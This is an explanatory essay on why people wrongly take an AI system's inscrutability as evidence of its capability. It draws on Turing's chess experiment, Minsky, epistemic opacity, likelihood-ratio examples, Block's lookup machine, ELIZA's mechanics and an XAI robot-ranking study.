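# Mistaking inscrutability for capability in judgments about AI systems

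## What the inference is and who first described it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is inscrutable when the people judging it cannot say how it produces its outputs. Its capability is what it can reliably do on a specified kind of task under specified conditions. People often treat inscrutability as a sign of capability, or of intelligence in general, although a system can have much of one and little of the other. People now have many occasions to make this inference because the most prominent AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule, and which even their developers only partly understand.

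Written as an argument, the inference is short:

- Premise: nobody can explain how this system does what it does.
- Conclusion: this system must be highly intelligent.

The conclusion does not follow from the premise alone, since a spreadsheet can be too tangled for anyone in the office to understand without being intelligent. The argument also needs the assumption, roughly, that systems nobody can explain tend to be more intelligent than systems somebody can explain. People who make the inference seldom state or defend this assumption. The inverse argument is that a system cannot be intelligent if somebody can explain how it works.

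Marvin Minsky described two opposing views of computers in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), an early survey of the field. He imagined a visitor to Earth who reads about "mechanical brains" that baffle their creators with prodigious intellectual performance, but who also finds people on all sides denouncing the machines for slavish obedience and dullness. If the visitor went to look, he would find a few general-purpose computers proving undistinguished theorems, playing certain games and telling hand-printed letters apart.

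### Turing's chess experiment

The British mathematician Alan Turing may have been the first to describe the psychology behind the inference as it applies to computers. He did so in the last section of "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, under the title "Intelligence as an emotional concept". *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) reproduces the main passage. Turing held that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if the behaviour seems to have little plan behind it, we feel little temptation to see intelligence. So one man might consider an object intelligent while another, who had "found out the rules of its behaviour", might not.

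Turing's remark about planning matters because unpredictability alone does not tempt an observer to see a mind. Radio static is unpredictable, for example, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. On Turing's account, the temptation arises when behaviour looks purposeful and the observer cannot explain it.

Turing then proposed an experiment with three people. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates a "paper machine", following written rules for choosing moves with pencil and paper, as a programmed computer would. Few people had access to a programmable computer in 1948. Turing wanted B to be both a mathematician and a chess player, so that B could work out the moves fairly quickly. C plays against an opponent in another room, with the moves relayed between them, and tries to tell whether the opponent is A or the paper machine. Turing wrote that C may find this quite difficult, and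 that he had done a less idealised version of the experiment himself. Elsewhere in the report, he mentioned that playing such a machine gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive. Users of ELIZA, a simple conversation program, would have the same feeling in the 1960s.

This is weak evidence, because Turing gave no number of games and no tally of C's guesses. But the arrangement is useful because B and C see the same moves. B has worked out each of the machine's moves from the rules and finds nothing mysterious in them, while C sees only moves that seem to aim at something. If they form different opinions of the machine, the difference must come from what each of them knows.

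Philosophers disagree about what Turing wanted his readers to conclude. Peter Millican takes the passage as a warning that our judgements of intelligence depend on our own assumptions. Bernardo Gonçalves reads it as a caution to people who had decided in advance that machines could never think. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, describes both readings and rejects them. On her view, Turing thought of intelligence as something like colour, in that the observer's response is part of the concept. An object is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, and a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average questioner in a suitable test. She relies on Turing's later test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in conversation. The machine succeeds if the questioner sees intelligence in it, which would be an odd requirement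 if Turing had thought such impressions merely misleading. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing’s Three Senses of “Emotional”*, adds that Turing thought the judgement also depends partly on the object's own properties, so his view does not reduce intelligence to opinion.

An evaluator, meaning anyone who has to judge what an AI system can do, such as a laboratory tester, regulator or reporter, doesn't have to settle this dispute. If Proudfoot is right, C's impression would have some bearing on whether the paper machine is intelligent, provided the test had proper controls, but it still wouldn't show how often the machine wins.

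Four years later, Turing described the opposite case. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio debate, he remarked that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we no longer regard it as thinking and see only "unimaginative donkey-work". The tendency to stop calling a machine's performance intelligent once we can see its mechanism later became known as the AI effect.

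### Minsky on respect and understanding

Minsky was blunter. In the last part of his survey, after describing programs that search, recognise patterns, learn and plan, he asked whether something was missing, since he had found nothing he could isolate as intelligence. He suspected that this was more a question of taste or dignity than of engineering. To him, "intelligence" meant little more than performances that "we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared it with depth in mathematics. A theorem seems deep until we really understand its proof, and then its content looks trivial, though we may still wonder how anyone found it. Programs also look trivial on inspection, because the high-level routines only hand control to other routines and the low-level ones are loops of trivial operations.

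If Minsky was right about what "intelligence" means, the inference is close to circular. Calling a system intelligent would mean that we respect what it does and cannot explain it. Anyone who then cited our inability to explain it as proof of intelligence would be repeating part of the definition, and would learn nothing about what the system can do next.

Minsky also warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that a program cannot think because we fail to find a seat of intelligence in it. We may not find one in people either. If we ever understand the structure of a human mind, it may also seem less mysterious, but nobody would conclude that humans had never been able to think.

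In the same survey, Minsky answered Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers. Samuel argued strongly against the idea of thinking machines because reliable computers only carry out their instructions. Minsky replied that this does not mean the programmer knows what will happen. A mathematician does not know all the consequences of a set of axioms, and a programmer may set up an evolving system whose limitations are unclear, and possibly incomprehensible, to the programmer. Minsky therefore accepted the premise of the inference, at least as a possibility, thirty years or more before it described everyday products. But he did not draw the conclusion, and said in the same passage that machines had not yet shown much intelligent activity.

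### Why a trained neural network is inscrutable

People had written the rules for most of the programs Minsky surveyed, even if nobody could foresee all the results. He also knew of research on neural nets, but expected them never to rival more deliberately designed systems at problem-solving. That forecast was wrong, and most of what people now call AI uses neural networks, whose rules nobody writes.

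Turing foresaw in 1950 that people would often not understand the learning machines they taught. He contrasted these machines with ordinary computing, and *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) quotes his description of the latter, in which the user's object is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. The teacher of a learning machine, he wrote in a passage that Proudfoot cites, will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside, though still able to some extent to predict how the pupil will behave.

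A junk email filter shows how this comes about. In the older approach, a programmer writes a rule, such as rejecting any message that mentions a lottery and comes from an unknown sender. Anyone can read the rule and object to it. A neural network contains no such rule. It takes the message as a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. The final output is a single number, used as the estimated probability that the message is junk. Before training, the weights are random, so the estimates are worthless.

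Training adjusts the weights. A training program feeds in a message that people have already labelled, compares the network's estimate with the label, and computes an error, E. For each weight w it works out the slope ∂E/∂w, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

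Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many messages until the error stops falling. Minsky's survey calls the same basic idea hill-climbing, which means exploring locally to find the steepest way up, moving that way, and repeating until improvement stops. Training goes downhill instead, because the aim is to reduce error. Any combination of weights that lowers the error will do, whether or not a person could read the resulting rules. The language models behind chatbots are first trained in the same way on a far larger scale, with billions of weights and the next piece of text in place of the label.

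The developer of such a network can print out every weight and still not know which patterns the network uses to make its predictions. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* explains that there are too many weights for anyone to monitor the adjustments directly, and that the finished model is no easier to inspect.

Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. In a mathematical proof, those elements would be the steps that justify the theorem. The process is *essentially* opaque to a person whose nature makes it impossible to know all of its relevant elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too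 fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person and a time, which fits the chess experiment, where the paper machine is opaque to C but transparent to B during the same game. Opacity can also end without any change in the system under study, such as a double pendulum. Humphreys discusses models whose equations only computers can currently solve, using numerical methods, and notes that if mathematicians found exact solutions, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

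The claim that nobody can explain an AI system leaves out who has tried and what stopped them. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) lists causes of opacity that other writers have proposed, including an observer's lack of technical skill, a failure to meet standards of best practice, and the nature of the observer. A reporter may be unable to explain a model because they lack training, and an engineer because a colleague kept poor records. Training and better records would solve these problems without any change to the model. The observer's limits may not account for every case, since Alvarado thinks some opacity has other sources, but people who call a model a mystery should at least specify who is unable to explain it.

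### Three kinds of not knowing

People who call an AI system a mystery may mean different things. Some mean that they don't know how it works. For example, a network sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious, and its developers cannot tell whether it responds to the mole's border, its colour or something in the background. Others mean that they don't know where an ability came from. Developers might train a language model to continue text, find afterwards that it can translate between two languages, and be unable to say which texts or which stage of training produced this ability. People may also mean that they don't know whether the system's output is correct, as when a mathematician reading a model's forty-page proof cannot tell whether a step in the middle holds, or why.

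Not knowing why an ability arose is a reason to suspect that the model has other abilities or weaknesses that nobody has looked for. People who can't tell whether its outputs are right have reason to be less confident in the system, because capability depends on getting things right. Yet a reader who can't follow the proof may be more impressed by it.

Closing one gap doesn't always close another. For example, a proof-checking program can establish that the proof is correct without showing how the model found it. Scientific instruments raise a similar question. Humphreys notes that philosophers of science have long argued over whether a user must know what happens between an instrument's input and output to know that its display represents something real.

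Minsky's survey includes the opposite case, a machine whose mechanism was fully known but whose capability was still in doubt. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, designed a machine to play a variant of the board game Hex on a network of equal resistors. One player tries to complete a short circuit between two boundaries, and the opponent tries to break the connection. The machine's only rule is to apply a voltage between the boundaries and select the resistor that carries the largest current. It played extremely well, and Minsky first wrote that although the strategy could make unsound moves in certain situations, no one seemed to have been able to force this during a game. In a later note in the text, he reported finding a strategy that defeats the machine on large boards. People had always known how the machine chose its moves, but studying its operating rule had not shown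 them where it would fail.

### Capability and intelligence

People who make this inference usually conclude that a system is "intelligent", and then expect it to succeed at the next task as well. That expectation is a second step and needs its own support. A capability claim is narrower and easier to check. Turing said his paper machine played "a not very bad game of chess". One could restate this as the claim that it plays about as well as weak players under ordinary rules, and settle it by counting results over enough games. Those results would not show how well it plays against strong opponents, let alone whether it can hold a conversation.

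Intelligence is a broader judgement than capability, and people disagree about what it consists of. Minsky observed in 1961 that there was no generally accepted theory of it, and the dispute over Turing's phrase "emotional concept" is partly about whether an observer's reaction belongs in the definition. Capability can be judged without settling these questions. For example, B and C can agree on the score even if they disagree about whether the paper machine thinks.

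An evaluator first considers how much ignorance about a system is worth as evidence, then separates the observer's impression from the system itself and checks whether test scores measure what they appear to measure. Next, the evaluator examines the outputs, including those they cannot follow, and what research can show about the model's internal computations. The evaluator words the capability claim last because it depends on the results of these checks.

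## Deciding how much inscrutability tells us about capability

A fact is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose nobody can explain how a neural network reads handwriting almost perfectly. People usually can't explain the networks that read handwriting badly either, so the lack of an explanation is very weak evidence that a network is capable.

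The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To use it, an evaluator writes the starting estimate as odds (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9) and multiplies:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate where it was.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 trained networks can do some task, such as spotting fraudulent invoices. Suppose also that 99% of the networks that can do it are inscrutable, meaning nobody can explain them, and so are 97% of those that can't. That makes 99 able networks and 873 unable ones that are inscrutable. Learning that a randomly chosen network is inscrutable should therefore raise an evaluator's estimate of the chance that it can do the task from 10% to 99 in 972, or 10.2%. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02.

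Suppose the evaluator gives the network a test that 90% of the able networks pass and 5% of the unable ones pass by luck. Of the 1,000 networks, 90 able ones and 45 unable ones would pass, so a pass raises the chance that the network is able from 10% to 67%. The likelihood ratio is 18. This fairly ordinary test changes the estimate by 57 percentage points, compared with about a fifth of a point for inscrutability.

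These figures are invented, but the conclusion depends little on them. For inscrutability to be as strong evidence of capability as the test, people would have to be able to explain more than 94% of the networks that fail at the task. Nobody has explained close to that share.

### When a failure to explain does count

An argument from ignorance treats the lack of a proof or an explanation as support for a claim. An example is "Nobody can show how this system does it by simple means, so it must be doing something profound." Such arguments can provide some support, because failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there if somebody looked and would probably have found it.

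For example, suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a network for classifying moles relies on the background of the photograph. She runs a check that would reveal this in 80% of the networks that do it and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the network relies on the background falls to 17%. If the check could catch only 10% of such networks, the chance would fall only to 47%, and if she never ran a check, it would stay at 50%.

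A thorough search that finds no shortcut can therefore be good evidence about a system's capability, but the fact that nobody knows how the system works usually isn't. Even a thorough search supports only a narrow conclusion. The engineer has learned that the network probably doesn't use the background, but it might still classify moles badly by some other method.

### Why the inference seems to work

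Inscrutability may be weak evidence of capability, but many people find it convincing. One reason could be that the two do go together when we compare very different kinds of system.

Suppose there are 500 hand-written programs and 500 trained networks, and the task is to describe what is in a photograph. People can explain all of the programs and none of the networks. Only 5% of the programs can do the task, compared with 40% of the networks. That makes 225 of the 1,000 systems, so a system picked at random has a 22.5% chance of being able to do it. If the evaluator learns that nobody can explain the system, the chance rises to 40%. In this example, inscrutability is evidence of capability, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

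But the evaluator has inferred only that the system is a trained network. Somebody who already knows that should start at 40% and stay there on hearing that nobody can explain it. Training on examples produces both the ability and the inscrutability, so the two go together across the whole collection, but among the networks, neither is a sign of the other. People who judge a chatbot or an image classifier today nearly always know that it is a trained network, so its inscrutability gives them no further evidence of its ability.

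The strength of the inference also depends on what else is in the collection. If we add 500 old business programs that nobody understands any more, and 5% of them can do the task, the share of systems that can do it is 16.7% overall and rises only to 22.5% among the inscrutable ones. Someone whose idea of an inscrutable system comes from AI products will find the inference more persuasive than someone who maintains old payroll software.

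Larger networks may be both more capable and harder to explain, which would make inscrutability some evidence of capability. But size would be better evidence, and an evaluator who already knows a network's size would learn little more from its inscrutability.

### Four combinations

If inscrutability and capability are separate properties, there should be systems with each one, with both and with neither. There are.

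Shannon's resistor machine for Hex, which chose its moves by measuring currents, played capably on ordinary boards although everybody knew its rule. About half a century later, *A hierarchical approach to computer Hex* set out the whole method of Hexy, which used the same physical idea. Hexy was then the strongest Hex program and had won a gold medal at the Computer Olympiad in August 2000. It works out which groups of cells a player can be sure of connecting, then combines that information through a model of an electrical resistor circuit, without searching huge numbers of possible continuations.

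| | Can do the task | Can't do the task |
|---|---|---|
| **People can explain it** | Hexy, at Hex | A short script that picks legal chess moves at random |
| **Nobody can fully explain it** | AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | A network like AlphaGo's before training, with random weights |

The bottom row is the more useful one for an evaluator. A network has the same number of weights before and after training, and nobody can read either set. We know that the untrained weights are random, and we know the procedure that set the trained ones, but in neither case can we say which features of a board position led to a particular output, except by repeating the arithmetic. Training has turned a useless system into a champion without making it less inscrutable or, as far as one can tell by looking at the numbers, more so.

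An early learning program also belongs near the bottom right, though less neatly. Minsky describes a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and made individual instructions more likely to reappear if the result was a success. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than random guessing would have. After several modifications it was only a little worse than chance. The program wasn't a complete mystery, because people understood the learning rule and Minsky could say roughly why it failed. But it shows that a machine can produce solutions nobody wrote or planned and still do worse than guessing.

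People can also understand a method perfectly and get no use from it. In a 1952 discussion that Proudfoot quotes, the mathematician Max Newman told Turing that it would take only an hour or so to write a routine for the Manchester computer that would find the best chess move by analysing every possible variation. The routine would need thousands of millions of years to run. A capability claim therefore has to include the conditions, such as the time available.

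### Unpredictable moves and predictable wins

Inferring capability from inscrutability is much easier to defend when the system is more skilled than the person judging it. Suppose a weak chess player could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He could then play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves he predicted. He can't play that well, so he can't always predict its moves. A system that is much better than us at something complicated must be partly unpredictable to us.

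Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, observed that a player facing a superior opponent can't predict the opponent's moves but can predict that the opponent will win. The more a move surprises the weaker player, the more confident he becomes of losing. The later article *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. According to the article, as we consider more intelligent programs, we become less sure of their exact actions and more sure of the final outcome.

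This argument is sound, but it shows that skill leads to unpredictability, which doesn't justify inferring skill from unpredictability. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, but also quotes Yudkowsky's own warning that the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence differs from the "noisy unpredictability" of a random number generator.

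A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* makes the difference exact. On each turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue could make. If there are 20 legal moves and he has no idea which it will choose, he can give each one 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities, so it plays a move he gave 5% with a 5% chance.

For any given next move, this observer assigns the same probability to Deep Blue playing it as to RandomBlue playing it. The two players are therefore equally unpredictable to him, and the likelihood ratio of every move is 1. Yet he expects Deep Blue to beat him and RandomBlue to play badly, because sooner or later RandomBlue will draw one of the blunders to which he gave a small probability.

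If he sees a very strange move, he should suspect that it is good for a reason he missed if he believes he is playing Deep Blue, but expect to win sooner if he believes he is playing RandomBlue. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* likewise pointed out that every surprising move by an opponent who plays completely at random makes you more confident of winning. Surprise strengthens whatever the observer already thought of the player. A person who already believes that a chatbot is brilliant will tend to read an incomprehensible answer as deep, while someone who thinks it is a random text generator will read the same answer as rubbish.

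The observer can tell the two players apart by their results, even if he can't explain or predict a single move. Suppose he expects to lose 99% of his games against Deep Blue and 11% against RandomBlue, and at first thinks he is equally likely to be facing either one. After one loss, the chance that his opponent is Deep Blue rises from 50% to 90%, and after a second loss it rises to almost 99%.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) explains what it means to believe that one player is more skilled than another. It compares Kasparov with "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player would make the same guess about either man's next move, because he can only look for the best move he can find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better consists in the probability he puts on Kasparov winning. This is a claim about capability, and it can turn out to be false. Both men's moves are beyond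 the weak player, so that fact doesn't help him decide which of them is better.

Readers of that post raised a good objection. We can't calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* follows two balls on slightly different paths through a collision to see how a small error in aim affects the prediction of a ball's path. Another reader mentioned a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

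One reply was that the odds at each bumper are enough to predict how a pinball game ends. With Kasparov, the odds of each move aren't enough, as RandomBlue shows, and one also has to know that he is trying to win. This answers the pinball objection, but I think the thermostat objection still holds, because a thermostat does choose its actions to produce a result.

Reliable success shows that a system is good at producing a particular result, just as a thermostat is good at keeping a room at 20°C. It doesn't show whether the system should be called "intelligent".

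Unpredictability is also a poor guide to capability. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is predictable to anyone who knows the basic strategy. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* acknowledges that an AI might be unpredictable because it searches among options that humans find hard to think about, but still be less competent than a human overall. It adds that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

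The same article describes showing someone from the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They couldn't tell it apart from a sketch of a useless machine, because they lack the facts needed to see why it would cool a house. They would have to switch on each machine and see whether the room got cooler.

Sometimes we might recognise skill without knowing what a system is for. In an example from *Vingean uncertainty*, people find a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. They can still infer that its makers were highly intelligent because they recognise some of the parts, such as superconducting cables that carry power efficiently. If they understood none of the machine, they would have much less evidence of its makers' intelligence.

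As Proudfoot recounts, Turing answered the old objection that machines can never surprise us by saying that they surprised him all the time. But he admitted that this was often because he had worked out what to expect in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". Simple machines will also surprise a careless observer, so that observer's surprise is weaker evidence of capability, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

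### Whether intelligence depends on the observer or the mechanism

The arithmetic so far has been about capability, but some philosophers think that the observer's reaction or the system's inner workings matter in their own right to whether a system is intelligent. Either view might seem to give inscrutability a larger role.

Proudfoot compares intelligence with colour, which makes intelligence what philosophers call a response-dependent concept. On her account, a computer is intelligent if it appears so to the interrogator in Turing's test, but a computer that fails the test might still be intelligent.

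The condition also limits who can judge. Turing wanted an average interrogator, which rules out AI experts. In a related proposal for teaching a learning machine, he wanted a competent schoolmaster who was "forbidden any detailed knowledge" of the machine's inner workings, so ignorance of the mechanism seems to have a formal role here.

This view still doesn't justify inferring capability from inscrutability. The judge's ignorance is part of the test's set-up, and the machine then has to appear intelligent in a conversation on almost any subject. A network with random weights is just as inscrutable to the judge, but it would fail in its first reply. The view also doesn't support people who stop calling a system intelligent once an engineer has explained it, because the engineer's reaction isn't the one that counts.

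In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent.

Block's best-known argument for this uses an imaginary machine. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length, such as an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a stored conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on. It would talk as sensibly as a person for the whole test. But it only looks things up, and he concludes that it has no intelligence of its own.

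Nobody could build Block's machine. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10^1477 possible strings of 1,000 characters. Even if only one in 10^1000 were sensible, that would leave about 10^477 sensible strings, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Proudfoot notes that Block concedes the machine is only logically possible, and she adds "in the actual world" to Turing's condition to exclude such machines. This protects her reading of Turing's test but doesn't refute Block, whose point about what the word "intelligent" means only requires the machine to be conceivable.

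Block's machine converses capably for up to an hour, and we know exactly how it works. If Block is right that it isn't intelligent, good conversation doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent, and we also need to know how the system works. We should then suspend judgement about the intelligence of a system nobody can explain. If Block is wrong and behaviour is enough, evaluators should look at the behaviour, and inscrutability is irrelevant. In either case, being unexplained doesn't make a system more likely to be intelligent.

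### The AI effect and "it only predicts the next word"

The AI effect encourages the reverse error of denying an ability because somebody has explained it. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who observed that every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. Krašovec points out that people say a task requires no intelligence only after a machine can do it.

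Krašovec explains this through self-awareness. We experience our own intelligence as awareness, so we find it hard to imagine one without the other. When a machine performs well but clearly isn't aware, we resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. This is plausible for some people, but his examples come from published critics of AI, so they don't show how common the reaction is or what causes it. Krašovec himself comes very close to the reasoning McCorduck was complaining about when he defines intelligence as requiring autonomous decisions and says that early AI was unintelligent because it applied preset rules.

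It can be fair, though, for critics to change their minds after a machine succeeds. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, foresaw that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking. Suppose someone believed that only a generally intelligent being could play master-level chess, and then a program did it by searching through millions of positions, but could do nothing else. That person has learned that chess is weaker evidence of general intelligence than they had thought. It is reasonable for them to say so, but not to deny that the program can really play chess.

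People often dismiss what a language model can do by saying that it "only predicts the next word." This roughly describes how developers first train these models, although they usually then train them to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. But it applies equally to a language model that can't add up a shopping bill and one that writes working software. If it applies to every capable model and every incapable one, its likelihood ratio is 1, and an evaluator can't use it to distinguish between them.

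The remark that a model "predicts the next word" is also little indication of how hard the task is. To predict what comes after "17 × 24 =" in a correct textbook, a model has to produce 408. It might have memorised the answer or calculated it, and the description fits both.

In the collection of 500 programs and 500 networks, learning that people can explain a system lowers the chance that it can do the task from 22.5% to 5%, but only because it reveals that the system is a program. If researchers explained one of the 200 able networks tomorrow, its past results would stay the same and it could still do the task. Researchers have explained small circuits inside some real networks, and those networks kept working as before.

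In the first example, with 1,000 networks, people could explain 1% of the able networks and 3% of the unable ones, or 1 able network and 27 unable ones. Learning that people can explain a network would therefore lower its chance of being able from 10% to 3.6%. This could happen in practice if simple networks are both easier to explain and less capable. So the AI effect might be partly right as a first guess about a network that nobody has tested.

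A few direct tests outweigh the evidence from inscrutability. Suppose a network passes three independent tests of the kind described earlier, each with a likelihood ratio of 18. The probability that it is capable rises from 10% to 99.8%. If the evaluator then learns that people can explain the network, the probability falls only to 99.5%. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and three tests with the same flaw may provide little more evidence than one.

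The content of an explanation can matter far more than whether one exists. If engineers find that a network detects fraudulent invoices by checking for one supplier's name, the evaluator should expect it to miss fraud by other suppliers. If they find that it adds up the line items and compares the result with the stated total, the evaluator has a reason to trust it on invoices from suppliers it hasn't encountered before, at least for fraud that leaves the sums wrong.

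## Separating the observer's impression from the system

People who watch an AI system form an impression of how clever it is. Part of that impression comes from the observers themselves, so an evaluator has to separate it from the system's results. An early, well-known case is ELIZA, the conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s.

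### How ELIZA produced its replies

Weizenbaum (1966) described the ELIZA program in enough detail for a reader to run it by hand. The program scanned the user's typed sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Each keyword had a list of decomposition rules, which were patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. When a pattern fitted, the program built its typed reply using a reassembly rule, a template that combined some of the parts with stock words.

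One of Weizenbaum's examples is "It seems that you hate me":

1. The program finds the keyword "you" and tries the decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME). Each 0 stands for any number of words, so the rule fits a sentence that contains "you" and ends with "me".
2. The rule cuts the sentence into four parts: "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where the 3 means "insert the third part here".
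4. The program prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU".

The program does this without using the meaning of "hate". The same two rules would turn "It seems that you photocopy me" into "What makes you think I photocopy you". If the user left out "me", the rule would not match and the program would try others, ending with (0 YOU 0), which fits any sentence that contains "you".

The rest of the program was just as mechanical. Some keywords outranked others, so the program would drop the keyword "you" if it found a higher-ranked one later in the sentence. Once it had a keyword, it discarded everything after the next comma or full stop, so it never processed more than one phrase or sentence at a time. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

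ELIZA could seem insightful when it reused something the user had said earlier. In a sample conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the user mentions early on that their boyfriend made them come there. Much later, the program displays a question about what else comes to mind about the user's father, and the user types "Bullies." ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend. A human therapist who asked this would have remembered the earlier remark and seen a possible connection between the two men. ELIZA produced this reply, its most impressive in the conversation, because it found no keyword in "Bullies" and fell back on the earlier remark.

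### What the user supplied

Weizenbaum made ELIZA a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he replies "Tell me about boats", you assume he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker makes this assumption, and that whether it is realistic is a separate question. The speaker also credits the listener with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, but Weizenbaum called these "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

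The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to credit a program with understanding that its outputs do not require. It is broader than inferring intelligence from inscrutability, because someone can feel that a program understands them without wondering how it works or whether anyone could explain it.

Weizenbaum had been interested in such illusions before he wrote ELIZA. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) describes a two-page article that Weizenbaum published in 1962, "How to make a computer appear intelligent". The article presented a simple strategy for the board game gomoku, but Weizenbaum was more interested in the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" that the program created. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study conversation between people and machines, including how people misinterpret what they read, and never meant to invent the chatbot.

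Weizenbaum later told the historian Pamela McCorduck that people create the same illusion for each other. At a cocktail party, someone may give a fitting reply to a remark they haven't really understood, and the conversation continues. He thought this was necessary and didn't consider it cheating. It seldom does much harm between people, because a human listener usually has most of the knowledge the speaker assumes, whereas ELIZA had none of it.

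Weizenbaum also wrote that a program's "magic crumbles away" once an explanation lets people understand its inner workings. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from a shelf marked "intelligent" to one for curios. He wanted his paper to have this effect on ELIZA's reputation.

People tend to stop calling a program intelligent once its workings are explained. This is known as the AI effect, but Weizenbaum recommended it. He was right about ELIZA, because the explanation lets us predict how the program will respond to new sentences. For example, it will ask about photocopying as readily as about hatred, which an evaluator could confirm in a minute.

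Weizenbaum made both claims without counting how many users thought that ELIZA understood them or checking whether an explanation changed their minds. Later researchers have come closer to testing such claims by showing people the same behaviour and varying only the information that comes with it.

### Three robots with identical behaviour

The most relevant experiment is in *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024). XAI, or explainable AI, is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped under a protective dome. To survive, they needed robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos of three robots succeeding and failing at this.

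All three robots used the same learning program. During training, it had learned a number for each action in each situation, called a Q-value, which estimates how much future reward the action will lead to. After training, it always took the action with the highest number. The researchers used the same sequences of moves for every robot, so there was no difference in capability between them. The robots differed only in their commentary:

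- The rationale robot gave a reason for each move in ordinary English.
- The action robot announced its moves, for example "I will move right".
- The numbers robot displayed the Q-values for its current situation, with no label to show what they measured or which action each one belonged to.

One group was 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course, who had already taken exams on this type of learning program. The other was 83 people from an online marketplace for paid tasks, who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone ranked the robots from first to third on five questions, with no ties, and gave written reasons.

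In the table, "level" means that the researchers found no statistically reliable difference.

| Question | AI students | People without AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Rationale first, numbers second, actions third | All three level |
| Understandability | Rationale first, actions second, numbers third | Rationale and actions level, numbers below both |
| Confidence in the robot | Rationale first, the other two level | Rationale and actions level, numbers below both |
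| Willingness to give it a second chance | Rationale first, the other two level | Rationale and actions level, numbers below both |
| Friendliness | Rationale first, actions second, numbers third | Rationale first, actions second, numbers third |

The AI students found the numbers robot harder to understand than the action robot, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm. One wrote that they did not understand its methodology but could see that it was "using some mathematical calculations". This was true, but the other two robots used exactly the same calculations. Some students also believed that they could use the numbers to repair the robot if it failed. The numbers would have been little help with that, because they were Q-values, which show how highly the program rates each action but not why.

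Some people in the other group inferred intelligence almost directly from their own incomprehension. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Another saw in the numbers a "mystery and aura of higher intelligence".

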